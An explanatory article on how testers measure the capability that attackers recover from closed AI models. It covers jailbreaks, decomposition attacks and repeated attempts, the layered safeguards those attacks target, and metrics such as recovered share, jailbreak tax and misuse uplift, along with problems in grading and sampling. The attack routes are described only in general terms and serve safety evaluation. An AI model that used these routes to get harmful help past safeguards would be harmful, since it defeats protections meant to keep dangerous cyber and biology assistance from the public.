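# How to measure how much refused capability determined users can recover from closed AI models

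## Closed models, refusals and ways around them

People can use a closed AI model only through its developer's service, such as a chat app or a paid programming interface. The developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) on its own servers, and so controls every safeguard. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, retrain them and remove the safeguards. The strongest models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI are closed. These models can do some tasks, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, that their developers don't want most people to use them for, so the model refuses those tasks or the service blocks them.

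Determined users can still get some of the help a model refuses to give. Companies, government institutes and independent groups try to estimate how much, because it matters to anyone deciding whether to release a model and how heavily to protect it.

### What a refusal leaves in place

Late in training, after a model has learned most of what it knows, developers teach it to refuse some requests. This changes how the model responds to a request but doesn't remove the skill the request calls for. Blocks applied from outside the model don't change it at all. A model's refused capability is what it could do on forbidden tasks if it did not refuse and nothing blocked it.

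Anthropic, for example, offers two versions of what *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, gives an idea of how much capability the safeguards block. In one test, the model received crashes that an earlier Claude model had found in Firefox 147 and had to turn them into exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to take control of a program. The test setup left out some of the browser's defences. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced a full working exploit in 245 of 250 trials.

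Fable 5.1 has identical weights, but Anthropic reports no cyber scores for it. The company's cyber evaluations consistently triggered its safeguards, so the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the results were nearly the same as Opus 4.8's own. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8. This is right for users who accept the block, but for users who try to get around it, the conclusion depends on how well the safeguards hold up. Anthropic judges that jailbreaking them is "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

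Developers also keep a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training or blocking, to find out how much capability there is to recover. Its score on the forbidden tasks usually serves as the capability ceiling, the level an attacker would reach if the model refused nothing. A version for vetted customers can still refuse requests. Mythos 5.1, for example, refuses many malicious ones, and Anthropic tested a separate helpful-only variant of it for skill at running influence campaigns.

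The amount of refused capability also depends on what the developer chooses to block, which changes over time. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. A good deal of biology therefore stopped being refused capability without an attack or a new model. Fable 5.2 then blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust, which is possible if most of the requests no longer blocked were harmless. Either way, an estimate of recovered capability means little without a date and a list of what the service forbade at the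 time.

### The layers around a closed model

A safeguard is anything that stops harmful help from reaching a user. Closed models have several, and they act at different moments.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline forbidden requests. Increasingly, developers also train it to refuse inputs that other AI models write to break it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparisons like this call for some caution because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote its fixed set of jailbreak prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly on them.

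Classifiers are separate AI systems that monitor the main model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic uses two in sequence for cyber requests to Fable 5.1. The first is a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations (its numerical state while it processes text). It screens everything. Anything it flags goes to a language model trained for the purpose, and both results are used to decide whether to block the conversation. On most of Anthropic's interfaces, a blocked user still gets an answer from a weaker model. This matters for measurement because a fluent reply to a forbidden request may have come from Opus 4.8, in which case the attacker has recovered nothing from Fable.

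Providers also monitor accounts over time. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on models of Claude Fable 5's class for 30 days when it launched that model in June 2026, partly to catch attacks spread across many requests. OpenAI looks for abuse after the fact and bans accounts. It also applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers higher risk, so the same request can succeed from one account and fail from another. A tester who opens a new account for every trial may therefore face weaker safeguards than a real attacker would after a week of suspicious activity.

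Some users can also get vetted access to less restricted versions. Much of the forbidden work is dual-use, since a company checking its own network needs many of the same techniques as someone breaking into one. If every customer got the same version, the developer would have to lock out the defenders or loosen the rules for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI instead gave full access to Astra's cyber abilities to a small group that included the US government and companies in its trusted access program. An attacker can still steal or borrow a trusted user's account, so OpenAI's threat model includes compromised trusted identities.

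*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, sorts safeguards by function. System safeguards stop a person who has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, while access safeguards keep that person out altogether. Maintenance safeguards are meant to keep the others effective as new attacks appear.

No single layer has to be perfect if the layers fail on different occasions. OpenAI therefore trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers, so that a classifier may still catch an input that gets past the model's refusals. The company worries less about any single answer that slips through on biological and chemical weapons, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, with a chance of a block or a ban at each. OpenAI presents this as a hypothesis, and it depends on monitoring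 that detects the attempts. A single answer can matter more in cybersecurity, and OpenAI also tracks one-off failures there that would enable an important step of a severe attack. Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible, and similarly wants any remaining jailbreaks to take enough time and resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

Developers could block more, but they would also refuse more legitimate requests. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, and some of those sessions were harmless. When Anthropic later added a new classifier, it acknowledged that the classifier would flag benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

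### Three routes around a refusal

Suppose that a developer has forbidden its model to solve today's newspaper crossword. A user can get the solution in three ways.

- A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give the forbidden help: the user disguises the request, and the model fills in the whole grid in one conversation.
- A decomposition attack splits the forbidden task into harmless-looking questions and combines the answers: the user asks in one chat for a Spanish river in four letters, in another for a synonym of "angry", and fills in the grid by hand.
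- Repeated attempts rely on chance: the user sends the request, or small variations of it, again and again until one answer gets through.

These target different layers. A jailbreak directly targets the refusal training and the classifiers. The most valuable kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on most forbidden requests in a domain, because whoever finds one can reuse it or share it without having to search again. Testers disagree about what counts as "most". FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, sets the cut-off at more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

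Decomposition mostly avoids refusals and classifiers because no single question is forbidden. Even a model that refused every forbidden request would answer the question about the Spanish river. To stop the attack, the developer has to connect questions that look unrelated, and a user can spread them over several sessions, accounts and products. But the user must already know how to split up the task and combine the answers, which can be much of the difficulty in making a weapon or breaking into a network.

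Repeated attempts can turn a small failure rate into a large one. If each try has an independent 1% chance of working, a hundred tries give about a 63% chance of at least one success. OpenAI accounts for this in one of its tests of Astra. The attacker gets a set number of attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. Repetition also makes the attacker easier to detect, because each failed try leaves a trace in the developer's logs.

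Real attackers combine these routes, and so do some tests. One of Anthropic's evaluations of Fable 5 combined jailbreaking with persistence by giving an automated attacker 400 turns to get help with a short offensive task. The attacker restarted or rewound the conversation whenever a safeguard blocked it. The tasks were mostly simple, and at launch Anthropic had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex and realistic work on its production system.

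### Who measures, and what each can see

Developers have the most information. They have the helpful-only model, so they know the most capability a user could recover. They also have logs of real use, and they can switch off one layer of safeguards at a time. OpenAI's published jailbreak tests of Astra, for example, attack the model without the classifiers that surround it in production. Such tests show which layer stops attacks, but they understate the defenses a real attacker faces. Developers also choose which results to publish. OpenAI released only a summary of its internal safeguards report on Astra and left out details that could help attackers. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking the whole argument.

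Government institutes get varying degrees of privileged access. The AI Security Institute has tested safeguards both before and after deployment, whereas members of the public can test them only after. Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report, had produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but the institute made progress towards one in a brief initial testing period. Some outside evaluators get even more access. Anthropic gives those it engages under its compliance framework versions of a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both, so they can compare performance with and without refusals.

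Independent testers with no such agreement have the same access as paying customers. They can send requests and read the responses, but they often don't know which layer stopped a failed attempt, and they have no helpful-only model to show what a full answer would look like. They can, however, test rival companies' models with the same attacks and publish the results without asking permission. FAR.AI points out that laboratories have usually compared a model's safeguards with those of its own predecessor, which shows whether the safeguards have improved but not whether they are good enough.

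### From refusing to recovering

The simplest test of safeguards is to send a list of forbidden requests and count the refusals. When the test includes an attack, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests for which the attack gets an answer that the grader counts as a success. One of Anthropic's external partners ran such a test on Fable 5, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the harmful single-turn requests. This result is reassuring about attackers who copy a technique from the internet and try it once, but it has little bearing on a skilled team with weeks to spend. The institute's progress on the same model suggests that such a team could get further.

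Testers have begun to ask how much useful help an attacker can obtain, who the attacker is, and what resources the attacker needs. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers say which threat actors their safeguards are meant to stop. A test then needs an attacker budget, which limits the time, money, skill, queries and accounts that the simulated attacker may use. FAR.AI reports its results in dollars. An attacker using its toolkit could find a universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 for $58. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that one would cost more than $14,000. Counting refusals would have missed most of this difference if the test had used plain requests that all three models refuse.

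A price does not measure how good the help is. An answer given under a jailbreak may be worse than the model's best work, and the jailbreak tax is the fraction of performance lost this way. The answer may also be no better than what the attacker could get elsewhere, for instance from an open-weight model. The weak baseline is the score the attacker can reach without the closed model. The recovered share is the fraction of the gap between the refused score and the ceiling that an attack closes, and misuse uplift is how far the attacked model's score exceeds the weak baseline.

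Governments and companies already act on judgements about how much refused capability users can recover. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that one jailbreak technique against Claude Fable 5 prompted US export controls within weeks of the model's launch. Companies' own policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger protection. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached its highest cybersecurity threshold, Critical, based on what the model can do with the right tools and access. It then released the model to the public because it judged that the safeguards would keep most users from using that ability.

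## Defining the share of capability recovered

Testers need four scores on the same set of forbidden tasks to work out how much refused capability an attacker recovers. The refused score is what the model gets when someone simply asks. The attacked score is what it gets under a particular attack and budget. The other two are the capability ceiling and the weak baseline.

In an invented example, a model scores 5 out of 100 when asked directly and 60 under attack. A helpful-only version of the model scores 80, which sets the ceiling, and an open-weight model scores 30, which sets the weak baseline.

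| Measure | Formula | Example | Decision it helps with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recovered share | (attacked − refused) / (ceiling − refused) | 55/75 = 73% | Are the safeguards strong enough to treat the capability as locked away? |
| Jailbreak tax | (ceiling − attacked) / ceiling | 20/80 = 25% | Can a risk assessment assume that attackers get worse answers? |
| Misuse uplift | attacked − weak baseline | 30 points | Does releasing the model add to what attackers can already do? |
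| Share of the model's advantage recovered | (attacked − weak baseline) / (ceiling − weak baseline) | 30/50 = 60% | How much of what only this model offers do the safeguards still protect? |

Three of these measures follow published definitions. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced the tax, and *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) defined misuse uplift. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) calls the formula in the last row "performance gap recovered". The recovered share combines published measures by replacing the weak baseline in that last formula with the refused score. It isn't itself an established measure.

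The measures can change independently. Suppose a better open-weight model comes out and scores 58. The uplift falls from 30 points to 2, which weakens the case for holding the closed model back, but the recovered share is still 73% because the safeguards are no better than before. If the developer instead improves the closed model so that its ceiling rises to 95, while attackers still get 60, the recovered share falls to 61% even though attackers can do as much as before. The recovered share therefore measures safeguards, and assessing danger also requires the attacked score and the uplift.

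The recovered share also becomes unstable when a model refuses very little. In Brown and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 77.7% on dangerous biology questions when asked directly. An attack on such a model might recover all of the small amount of capability it refused, and the resulting "100%" would mostly reflect how small that amount was.

All four scores need the same grader and the same effort to get good answers. If a tester tries ten ways of phrasing each question when attacking the model but only one on the helpful-only model, the ceiling comes out too low and the tax looks smaller than it is. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by taking the best of ten prompting strategies both with and without a jailbreak. A recovered share above 100% usually means that the ceiling was underestimated or that the scores are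 noisy. With only 50 tasks, an attacked score of 60 has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way, which alone puts the recovered share anywhere from 55% to 91%.

### What the attack success rate leaves open

The attack success rate depends on what the grader counts as success, so the four scores don't determine it. If tasks are pass/fail and the grader counts only correct answers, the attack success rate in the example is the attacked score, 60%. If the grader counts any reply that isn't a refusal, the rate could be anything from 60% to 100%.

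In practice the gap can be much wider. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data. The attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when an AI grader also checked how specific and convincing the reply was. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final replies were just the request translated back into English.

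The number of tries also matters. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate is the share of *goals* an attacker achieves, however many attempts each one takes. They describe an earlier study that reported 89% for its own method, after sampling 392 answers per request and keeping the most promising, and 31% for a rival that got one answer per request. Even a 1% chance per try grows to about 98% over 392 independent tries, so these figures can't show which method is better. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, 50 times each, at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests.

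I.e., two attack success rates are comparable only if the testers used the same definition of success and allowed the same number of tries.

### Getting an answer and getting a good one

An attacked score of 60 can have different causes. The attack might get every request past the safeguards but disguise the requests in a way that makes the model's answers worse, so they score only 60. Or it might get 75% of requests past, with answers as good as the helpful-only model's, which score 80. If blocked requests score zero, the overall score is again 60.

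The developer should worry more about the attack that gets 75% of requests through. An attacker can retry the blocked quarter with small variations, and any that get through will receive full-quality answers, so the score may soon be close to 80. When the disguise degrades the answers, retrying helps less and the attacker needs a different disguise.

Published versions of the tax treat these cases differently. Nikolić and colleagues count only the answers that got through, so they would report a tax of 25% for the confusing disguise and zero for the attack that is sometimes blocked. The formula in the table gives 25% for both because it divides by the whole benchmark. Zhu and colleagues use the same denominator, but they ran their jailbreaks on harmless questions, where there was little to block. When comparing taxes from two papers, it helps to check which version each one uses.

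The two parts multiply exactly if testers measure them on the same answers:

attacked score = chance of getting past the safeguards × average quality of the answers that got past

Studies often don't measure compliance and quality on the same answers. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a FAR.AI project for open-weight models, multiplies a model's rate of compliance with dangerous open-ended questions by its accuracy on a separate set of harmless multiple-choice questions. Dombrowski and colleagues used separate sets because they knew of no benchmark of realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one could itself be a security risk. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks get past Anthropic's classifiers on 25 harmful biology prompts, but measured answer quality on harmless benchmarks.

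Multiplying the average rate at which an attack gets through by the average score of the model's answers gives the wrong result if the requests that get through would score differently from the ones that don't. Suppose the attack always gets through on half of the tasks, where the model's answers score 20%, and never gets through on the other half, where its answers would have scored 100%. The averages are 50% and 60%, so the product is 30%, but the attacker actually gets 10%. The difference is the covariance between the two quantities, here −20 points. If the attack instead tends to get through on the tasks the model is good at, the product is too low.

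*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared 37 jailbreaks and found that the ones that made models most willing to answer tended to make the answers worse. Multiplying average willingness by average quality across all 37 would therefore overstate what attackers get. The paper's grader multiplies the two within each answer, so a refusal scores zero and any other answer gets the average of its ratings for how specific and how convincing it is.

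Multiplying separate measurements seems reasonable when they concern the same attack on the same model and the tester has checked that the attack gets through about equally often on easy and hard tasks. Otherwise the product is a rough guess.

### Correcting for guesses

Many capability tests are multiple choice. Random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, but a refusal counts as a wrong answer. This is why GPT-5 scored 1.3%, well below chance, when Brown and colleagues asked it 50 dangerous biology questions directly. An attacker who gets a refusal can still guess, so this score exaggerates how much capability the refusals withhold.

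The remedy has two steps. Give each refusal the score of a random guess, then rescale every score so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 100:

corrected score = 100 × (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

Suppose the tasks in the example were four-option questions, and the model answered 5 out of 100 correctly and refused the other 95. Guessing on those 95 would add about 24 points, raising the refused score to 29 before rescaling. If the model under attack and the other two models answered every question, the corrected scores are 5 for refused, 7 for the weak baseline, 47 for attacked and 73 for the ceiling.

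Rescaling the scores to correct for guessing lowers the recovered share from 73% to 61%, because some of the apparent recovery was only the model guessing instead of refusing. The tax rises from 25% to 36%, and the uplift from 30 points to 40. The share of the model's advantage stays at 60%, because rescaling multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same factor.

Correcting for guessing can change the size of a published jailbreak tax. Zhu and colleagues don't make this correction. On a four-option biology test, their 28 jailbreaks lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's average score from 82.2% to 55.1%, a tax of 33% without the correction and 47% with it. For the much stronger Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, the correction only raises the tax from about 2% to 3%. The correction assumes that a jailbroken model guesses when it can't work out the answer. If the model produces something unreadable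 instead, the tester should treat that as a refusal.

Dombrowski and colleagues get around refusals by taking the answer letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, even if the model was about to refuse. A developer could do this with its own closed model, but outside testers often don't have access to the probabilities.

### What averages hide

Averaging the recovered share over tasks can hide a serious problem for the developer. If an attack fully recovers capability on one of ten equally weighted tasks and none on the other nine, the recovered share is about 10%, even if that one task is the most dangerous of the ten.

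Safeguards do seem to be uneven in this way. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much computing an attack needed to succeed on half of the requests in a category. For one small open-weight model with extra safety training, harassment required the most computing, about five times as much as cybercrime, which required the least. Testers should therefore report recovery for each task, or at least for each kind of harm, along with the average.

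Long tasks also distort averages if the attacker needs every step to be right. Suppose a task has ten steps and errors are independent. A helpful-only model that gets 98% of steps right finishes the whole task 82% of the time. A jailbroken model that gets 90% right finishes it 35% of the time. The tax is 8% if testers score individual steps and 57% if they score finished tasks.

Kaunismaa and colleagues, writing about dangerous chemistry, note that one small mistake can ruin a whole procedure. Graders that award partial credit can miss such a mistake. When the researchers had a model insert realistic mistakes into good answers, a grading scheme based on technical keywords lowered the score for only 10.5% of the altered answers.

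I don't think testers should always score only finished tasks, though. An attacker who notices that a step has failed can go back and ask about it. This is easy with code, which the attacker can run, and much harder with a laboratory procedure. So a score that counts only finished tasks and allows no retries is probably too low for cyberattacks, while partial credit is probably too generous for chemistry.

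### The average attack or the best one

Testers usually try many attacks, or many settings of the same attack, and the measured success rate depends heavily on which result they report. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested one request-encoding attack on Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, in 36 settings. The best setting succeeded on 81% of requests and the average setting on 16%. For each of the 100 requests, at least one setting succeeded.

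Two proposed measures supplement the usual success rate. The first is the gap between the average and the best, divided by the best, and it equals 0.80 here. The second is union coverage, the share of requests on which at least one setting works, and it equals 100%.

The best attack matters more than the average one for a decision about release, because attackers don't choose at random and can share what works. The average mostly describes careless attackers, though it can also help check whether a new safeguard works against attacks in general. It can also overstate the jailbreak tax. Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost an average of 7.7% of its performance across the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tried, but only 2% under the one they consider strongest.

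Union coverage can instead overstate the capability recovered, because an attacker who has 36 answers to the same question still has to work out which is right. Someone who wants an exploit can run all 36, but testing 36 laboratory procedures would be expensive.

Grader errors also matter more when only one of many answers has to pass. A grader that wrongly passes 1% of useless answers will pass at least one in a set of 90 useless answers about 60% of the time. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each unmodified request 100 times, keyword matching counted at least one success for every request, while the stricter grader did so for only half of them.

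A fairer procedure is to use one set of tasks to pick the best attack, measure that attack on a different set, and make the simulated attacker commit to one answer per task unless a real attacker could test several.

### Recovery as a curve

Every number so far depends on the attacker budget. A tester who reports a recovered share of 73% has picked a budget, and a different budget might have given 20%. It would be more informative to report the attacked score at several budgets and draw a curve. The example might look like this, with hours of expert work as the budget:

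| Hours | Attacked score | Recovered share | Misuse uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 4% | −22 points |
| 10 | 20 | 20% | −10 points |
| 100 | 60 | 73% | 30 points |
| 1,000 | 62 | 76% | 32 points |

A single recovered share doesn't show how the attacked score depends on the attacker's time. The score passes the weak baseline of 30 somewhere between 10 and 100 hours, so an attacker with less time than that would do better with the free open-weight model. After 100 hours, extra time raises the score by almost nothing.

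Ehghaghi and colleagues have drawn curves of this kind for small open-weight models, with computing power as the budget and the share of successful attacks as the outcome. They borrow the idea of a "work factor" from computer security, meaning the effort needed to break into a system. They summarise each curve by the computing power needed to reach 50% success and by the average success per unit of computing power, calculated from the area under the curve.

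A single number would miss some of their results. Under one attack, in which another model keeps rewriting the request, a model with extra safety training resisted worse than the original at small budgets and better at large ones, so which of the two is safer depends on the attacker's budget. Another attack, which they developed on a small model and transferred to a larger one, levelled off at about 15% success, so a larger budget would not have helped. Between the smallest and largest of three related models, the computing needed for 50% success rose 20-fold under one attack but only 2.8-fold under another. The second attack needed much less computing and still succeeded on 94% of requests to the largest model.

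These curves stop at ten queries and treat success as all or nothing, so their shapes probably don't carry over to closed models. Computing is also a poor measure of the resources that attacks on closed models use up, which are largely expert time and accounts that get banned. But the method is easy to adapt by replacing the success rate with the attacked score, and computing with whatever limits the attacker.

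Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, offer a simpler alternative, a success rate that gives less credit when an attack needs extra calls to the model, because repetition makes an attack easier to detect. A success on the first call counts as 1. The penalty grows with the square of the number of extra calls, and a success that uses all the allowed calls counts as 0.8. They recommend reporting this adjusted rate alongside the ordinary one.

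This is convenient for ranking attacks, but the discount depends heavily on the tester's choices. In their results, an attack with a limit of 20 steps lost exactly a fifth of its success rate on all three models, because they counted every success as having used all 20 steps. An attack with a limit of 250 steps lost about 15%. Readers can't work out from the discounted score what an attacker could get with 20 steps, or with 250.

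A recovery curve should show the best attack found at each budget, the margin of error, and the point where testing stopped, with the ceiling and weak baseline as horizontal lines. The curve is only a lower bound on what attackers can recover. If it is flat at the right-hand end, the safeguards may be holding or the testers may have run out of ideas.

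## Choosing the tasks, the ceiling and the scoring

A recovery curve is only useful if the tasks are chosen well. If the model never refused the tasks, an attack has nothing to recover. If a free open-weight model can do them, recovering the capability gives an attacker nothing new. If no model can do them, every attack fails, no matter how weak the safeguards are.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, a later version of the paper that defined misuse uplift, therefore set three conditions for a test question:

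- Weak models fail it.
- Models with safeguards refuse it.
- Helpful-only models can answer it.

Most older test sets break at least one of these. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, is too easy. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, solves more than 90% of it with minimal prompting, so the weak baseline is already close to the ceiling and no attack can show much misuse uplift. WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, was deliberately limited to knowledge that is only adjacent to the dangerous kind, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions without refusing. The refused score is then about the same as the ceiling, which makes the recovered share unstable.

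Some requests have no good answer. Souly and colleagues found one that asks for classified information about nuclear weapons and another that asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" without listing any.

Meeting all three conditions at once is hard because a task's danger and its difficulty are separate properties. Brown and colleagues also tried difficult maths questions and standard jailbreak requests, but none was both hard enough and reliably refused.

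### From 4,800 candidates to 50 questions

Brown and colleagues started from WMDP and had GPT-4.1 rewrite its questions into more dangerous versions on the same topics. They then filtered the results for biology in three steps:

| Step | Questions left | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 writes candidates | 4,800 | |
| Several strong helpful-only models all agree on the answer | 4,042 | 84% |
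| Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuses the question | 1,227 | 30% |
| Two weaker open-weight models get it wrong in at least four of five runs | 50 | 4% |

(The paper's appendix gives different counts: 7,500 candidates over three rounds and 57 survivors, of which the researchers dropped the seven most repetitive.)

The last step removed 96% of the remaining questions, so most of what Claude refused was easy for a weak model. A test built only from refused questions would mainly have measured access to information that attackers could already get elsewhere.

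The answer key may contain errors because it relies on agreement between models, which can share a mistake. The difficulty filter makes this worse, because a weak model that gives the true answer to a question with a wrong key appears to fail it. If 1% of the 1,227 refused questions had a wrong key, most of those roughly 12 questions would pass the filter, and they could make up nearly a quarter of the final 50. There is some evidence against a problem this large. Across ten models that rarely refuse, scores on the new questions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with general ability in biology, and many errors in the key would have weakened that correlation.

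The conditions also depend on which models the tester filtered with. OpenAI's o3-mini could do so well when asked directly because the refusals came from a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Similarly, the questions were hard for Qwen2.5-7B, but Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, got 73% of them right without help. A set like this goes out of date as open-weight models improve, so testers should rerun the difficulty filter with the best one available.

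### The error that 50 questions leave

If the questions are a random sample of the tasks that matter, the standard error of a score is

standard error = √(score × (1 − score) / number of questions)

For a score of 73% on 50 questions this is 6.3 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 12 points either way.

Brown and colleagues report much smaller errors for some results. With GPT-5's help, both Qwen3-235B and an attacker using Kimi K2, another open-weight model, scored between 73% and 76%, with errors of 2 points. Qwen3-235B's unaided 73% has an error of 6 points. Sampling error depends only on the score and the number of questions, so two scores of 73% on the same 50 questions should have the same sampling error. The published errors probably describe how much the score varied across repeated runs. Repeating a run doesn't show how the model would have done on 50 different questions.

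Testing two attacks on the same questions makes the comparison somewhat more precise, because a question that is easy for one attack is usually easy for the other. Suppose an attack raises the number of right answers from 34 to 39 out of 50. If it gained five questions and lost none, the standard error of the 10-point rise is about 4 points. If it gained ten and lost five, the standard error is nearly 8 points. Testers should therefore publish results for each question, or at least the number gained and lost.

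A tester needs about 384 questions to bring the margin on a single score down to 5 points, which would take some 37,000 candidates at the rate in the table. More candidates from the same source wouldn't necessarily help, because all 50 questions come from WMDP or from ten other topics that the researchers picked, and the formula can't account for dangerous topics outside these sources.

### Real requests, artificial refusals and stand-ins

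Testers don't have to use dangerous questions. They can also teach a model to refuse harmless ones, or apply jailbreaks to an ordinary benchmark.

| Kind of task | Example | What the tester has to assume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real forbidden requests | Brown and colleagues | The grader can recognise a correct answer |
| Harmless questions that a model has been made to refuse | Nikolić and colleagues | Breaking an artificial refusal affects answers in the same way as breaking a real one |
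| Harmless benchmarks as stand-ins | Zhu and colleagues | Skill on the benchmark, and any loss of it under a jailbreak, carries over to dangerous tasks |

Only real requests test all of a developer's safeguards as an attacker would encounter them. But they are the hardest to grade and the riskiest to publish, so Brown and colleagues share their questions only with researchers who apply for access.

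Nikolić and colleagues wanted questions with answers that anyone could check, so they used biology and maths. They made models refuse one of these subjects, either by instructing them to or by training them to. Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of school maths questions when instructed and 95.5% when trained. However, a refusal added quickly may behave differently from one that a developer has spent months strengthening. A model with real safety training might also stay vague about a dangerous subject after it has started to answer, and there is no reason to expect this from a model trained to refuse arithmetic.

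They addressed part of this with a set called EvilMath, which rewords school maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking so that a model's safety training makes it refuse. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them. Rewording can itself make a problem harder, so they also wrote UnicornMath, which uses magical creatures instead, and kept only the problems whose UnicornMath version the model answered correctly. Llama 3.1 405B scored 95.1% on the original benchmark but only 52.0% on UnicornMath, where there was nothing to refuse. Without this control, a tester could have blamed a jailbreak for a loss of accuracy that the rewording caused.

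Zhu and colleagues took their harmless questions from five science benchmarks, including WMDP and two tasks from LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks. In Brown and colleagues' comparison, scores on WMDP's biology questions barely correlated with general ability in biology (0.11), whereas their own questions behaved much like LAB-Bench. LAB-Bench therefore looks like the better stand-in for difficult forbidden biology, but an average over all five benchmarks gives WMDP as much weight as the better stand-ins.

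A sensible approach uses real requests to measure how often an attack gets through, and harmless questions with known answers to measure how the attack affects quality. Multiplying the two results calls for the usual caution.

### Obtaining a ceiling

Developers can take the ceiling from their helpful-only models, but outside testers usually can't. Nikolić and colleagues got around this by adding their own refusals to models, so they could test each model before and after the change. They also asked developers to give researchers access to unaligned versions of their models, which would allow the same comparison on harmful tasks.

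Testers without such access have to use a substitute:

- They can use a harmless stand-in and take the score without a jailbreak as the ceiling.
- They can remove the refusals from an open-weight model of similar general ability and test that. This doesn't work well for the strongest closed models, since by definition no open-weight model matches them.
- They can predict the ceiling from the closed model's scores on harmless benchmarks, if other models' scores on the two kinds of task rise together. Brown and colleagues' correlation of 0.94 is encouraging, but it comes from only ten models, and a prediction for a model stronger than all of them would be rough.
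- They can take the highest score that any attack has reached. This is only a lower bound on the ceiling, and the best attack then has a recovered share of 100% by construction.

Even with a helpful-only model, the measured ceiling is too low if the tester fails to get the model's best performance, a problem called under-elicitation. Zhu and colleagues encountered this without any refusals. In their standard setup, Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Anthropic's published results. They added a second configuration with no limit on how long the model could think.

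How much the prompt matters depends on the task. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best prompt that asked for reasoning beat a plain request for the answer by 25 points, averaged over the models. On WMDP's biology questions, the difference was 1 point. A tester who asked only for the answer would therefore set the ceiling far too low on GPQA Diamond but nearly right on WMDP's biology questions.

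In the earlier invented example, the refused score is 5, the attacked score is 60 and the true ceiling is 80. If the tester prompts the helpful-only model poorly and measures a ceiling of 65, the recovered share rises from 73% to 92% and the jailbreak tax falls from 25% to 8%. This understates both the strength of the safeguards and the danger of the model. If the same poor prompting also lowers the attacked score to 45, the recovered share is 67%, which is close to the truth, but a risk assessment would then underestimate by 15 points what a more careful attacker could achieve.

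Trying many prompts and keeping the best result also inflates the score, though this is a smaller problem. On 50 questions, the best of ten equally good prompts could beat its true score by about 11 points through luck if the prompts' errors were independent. In practice the errors overlap, so the effect is smaller. As with picking the best attack, the remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and measure its score on another.

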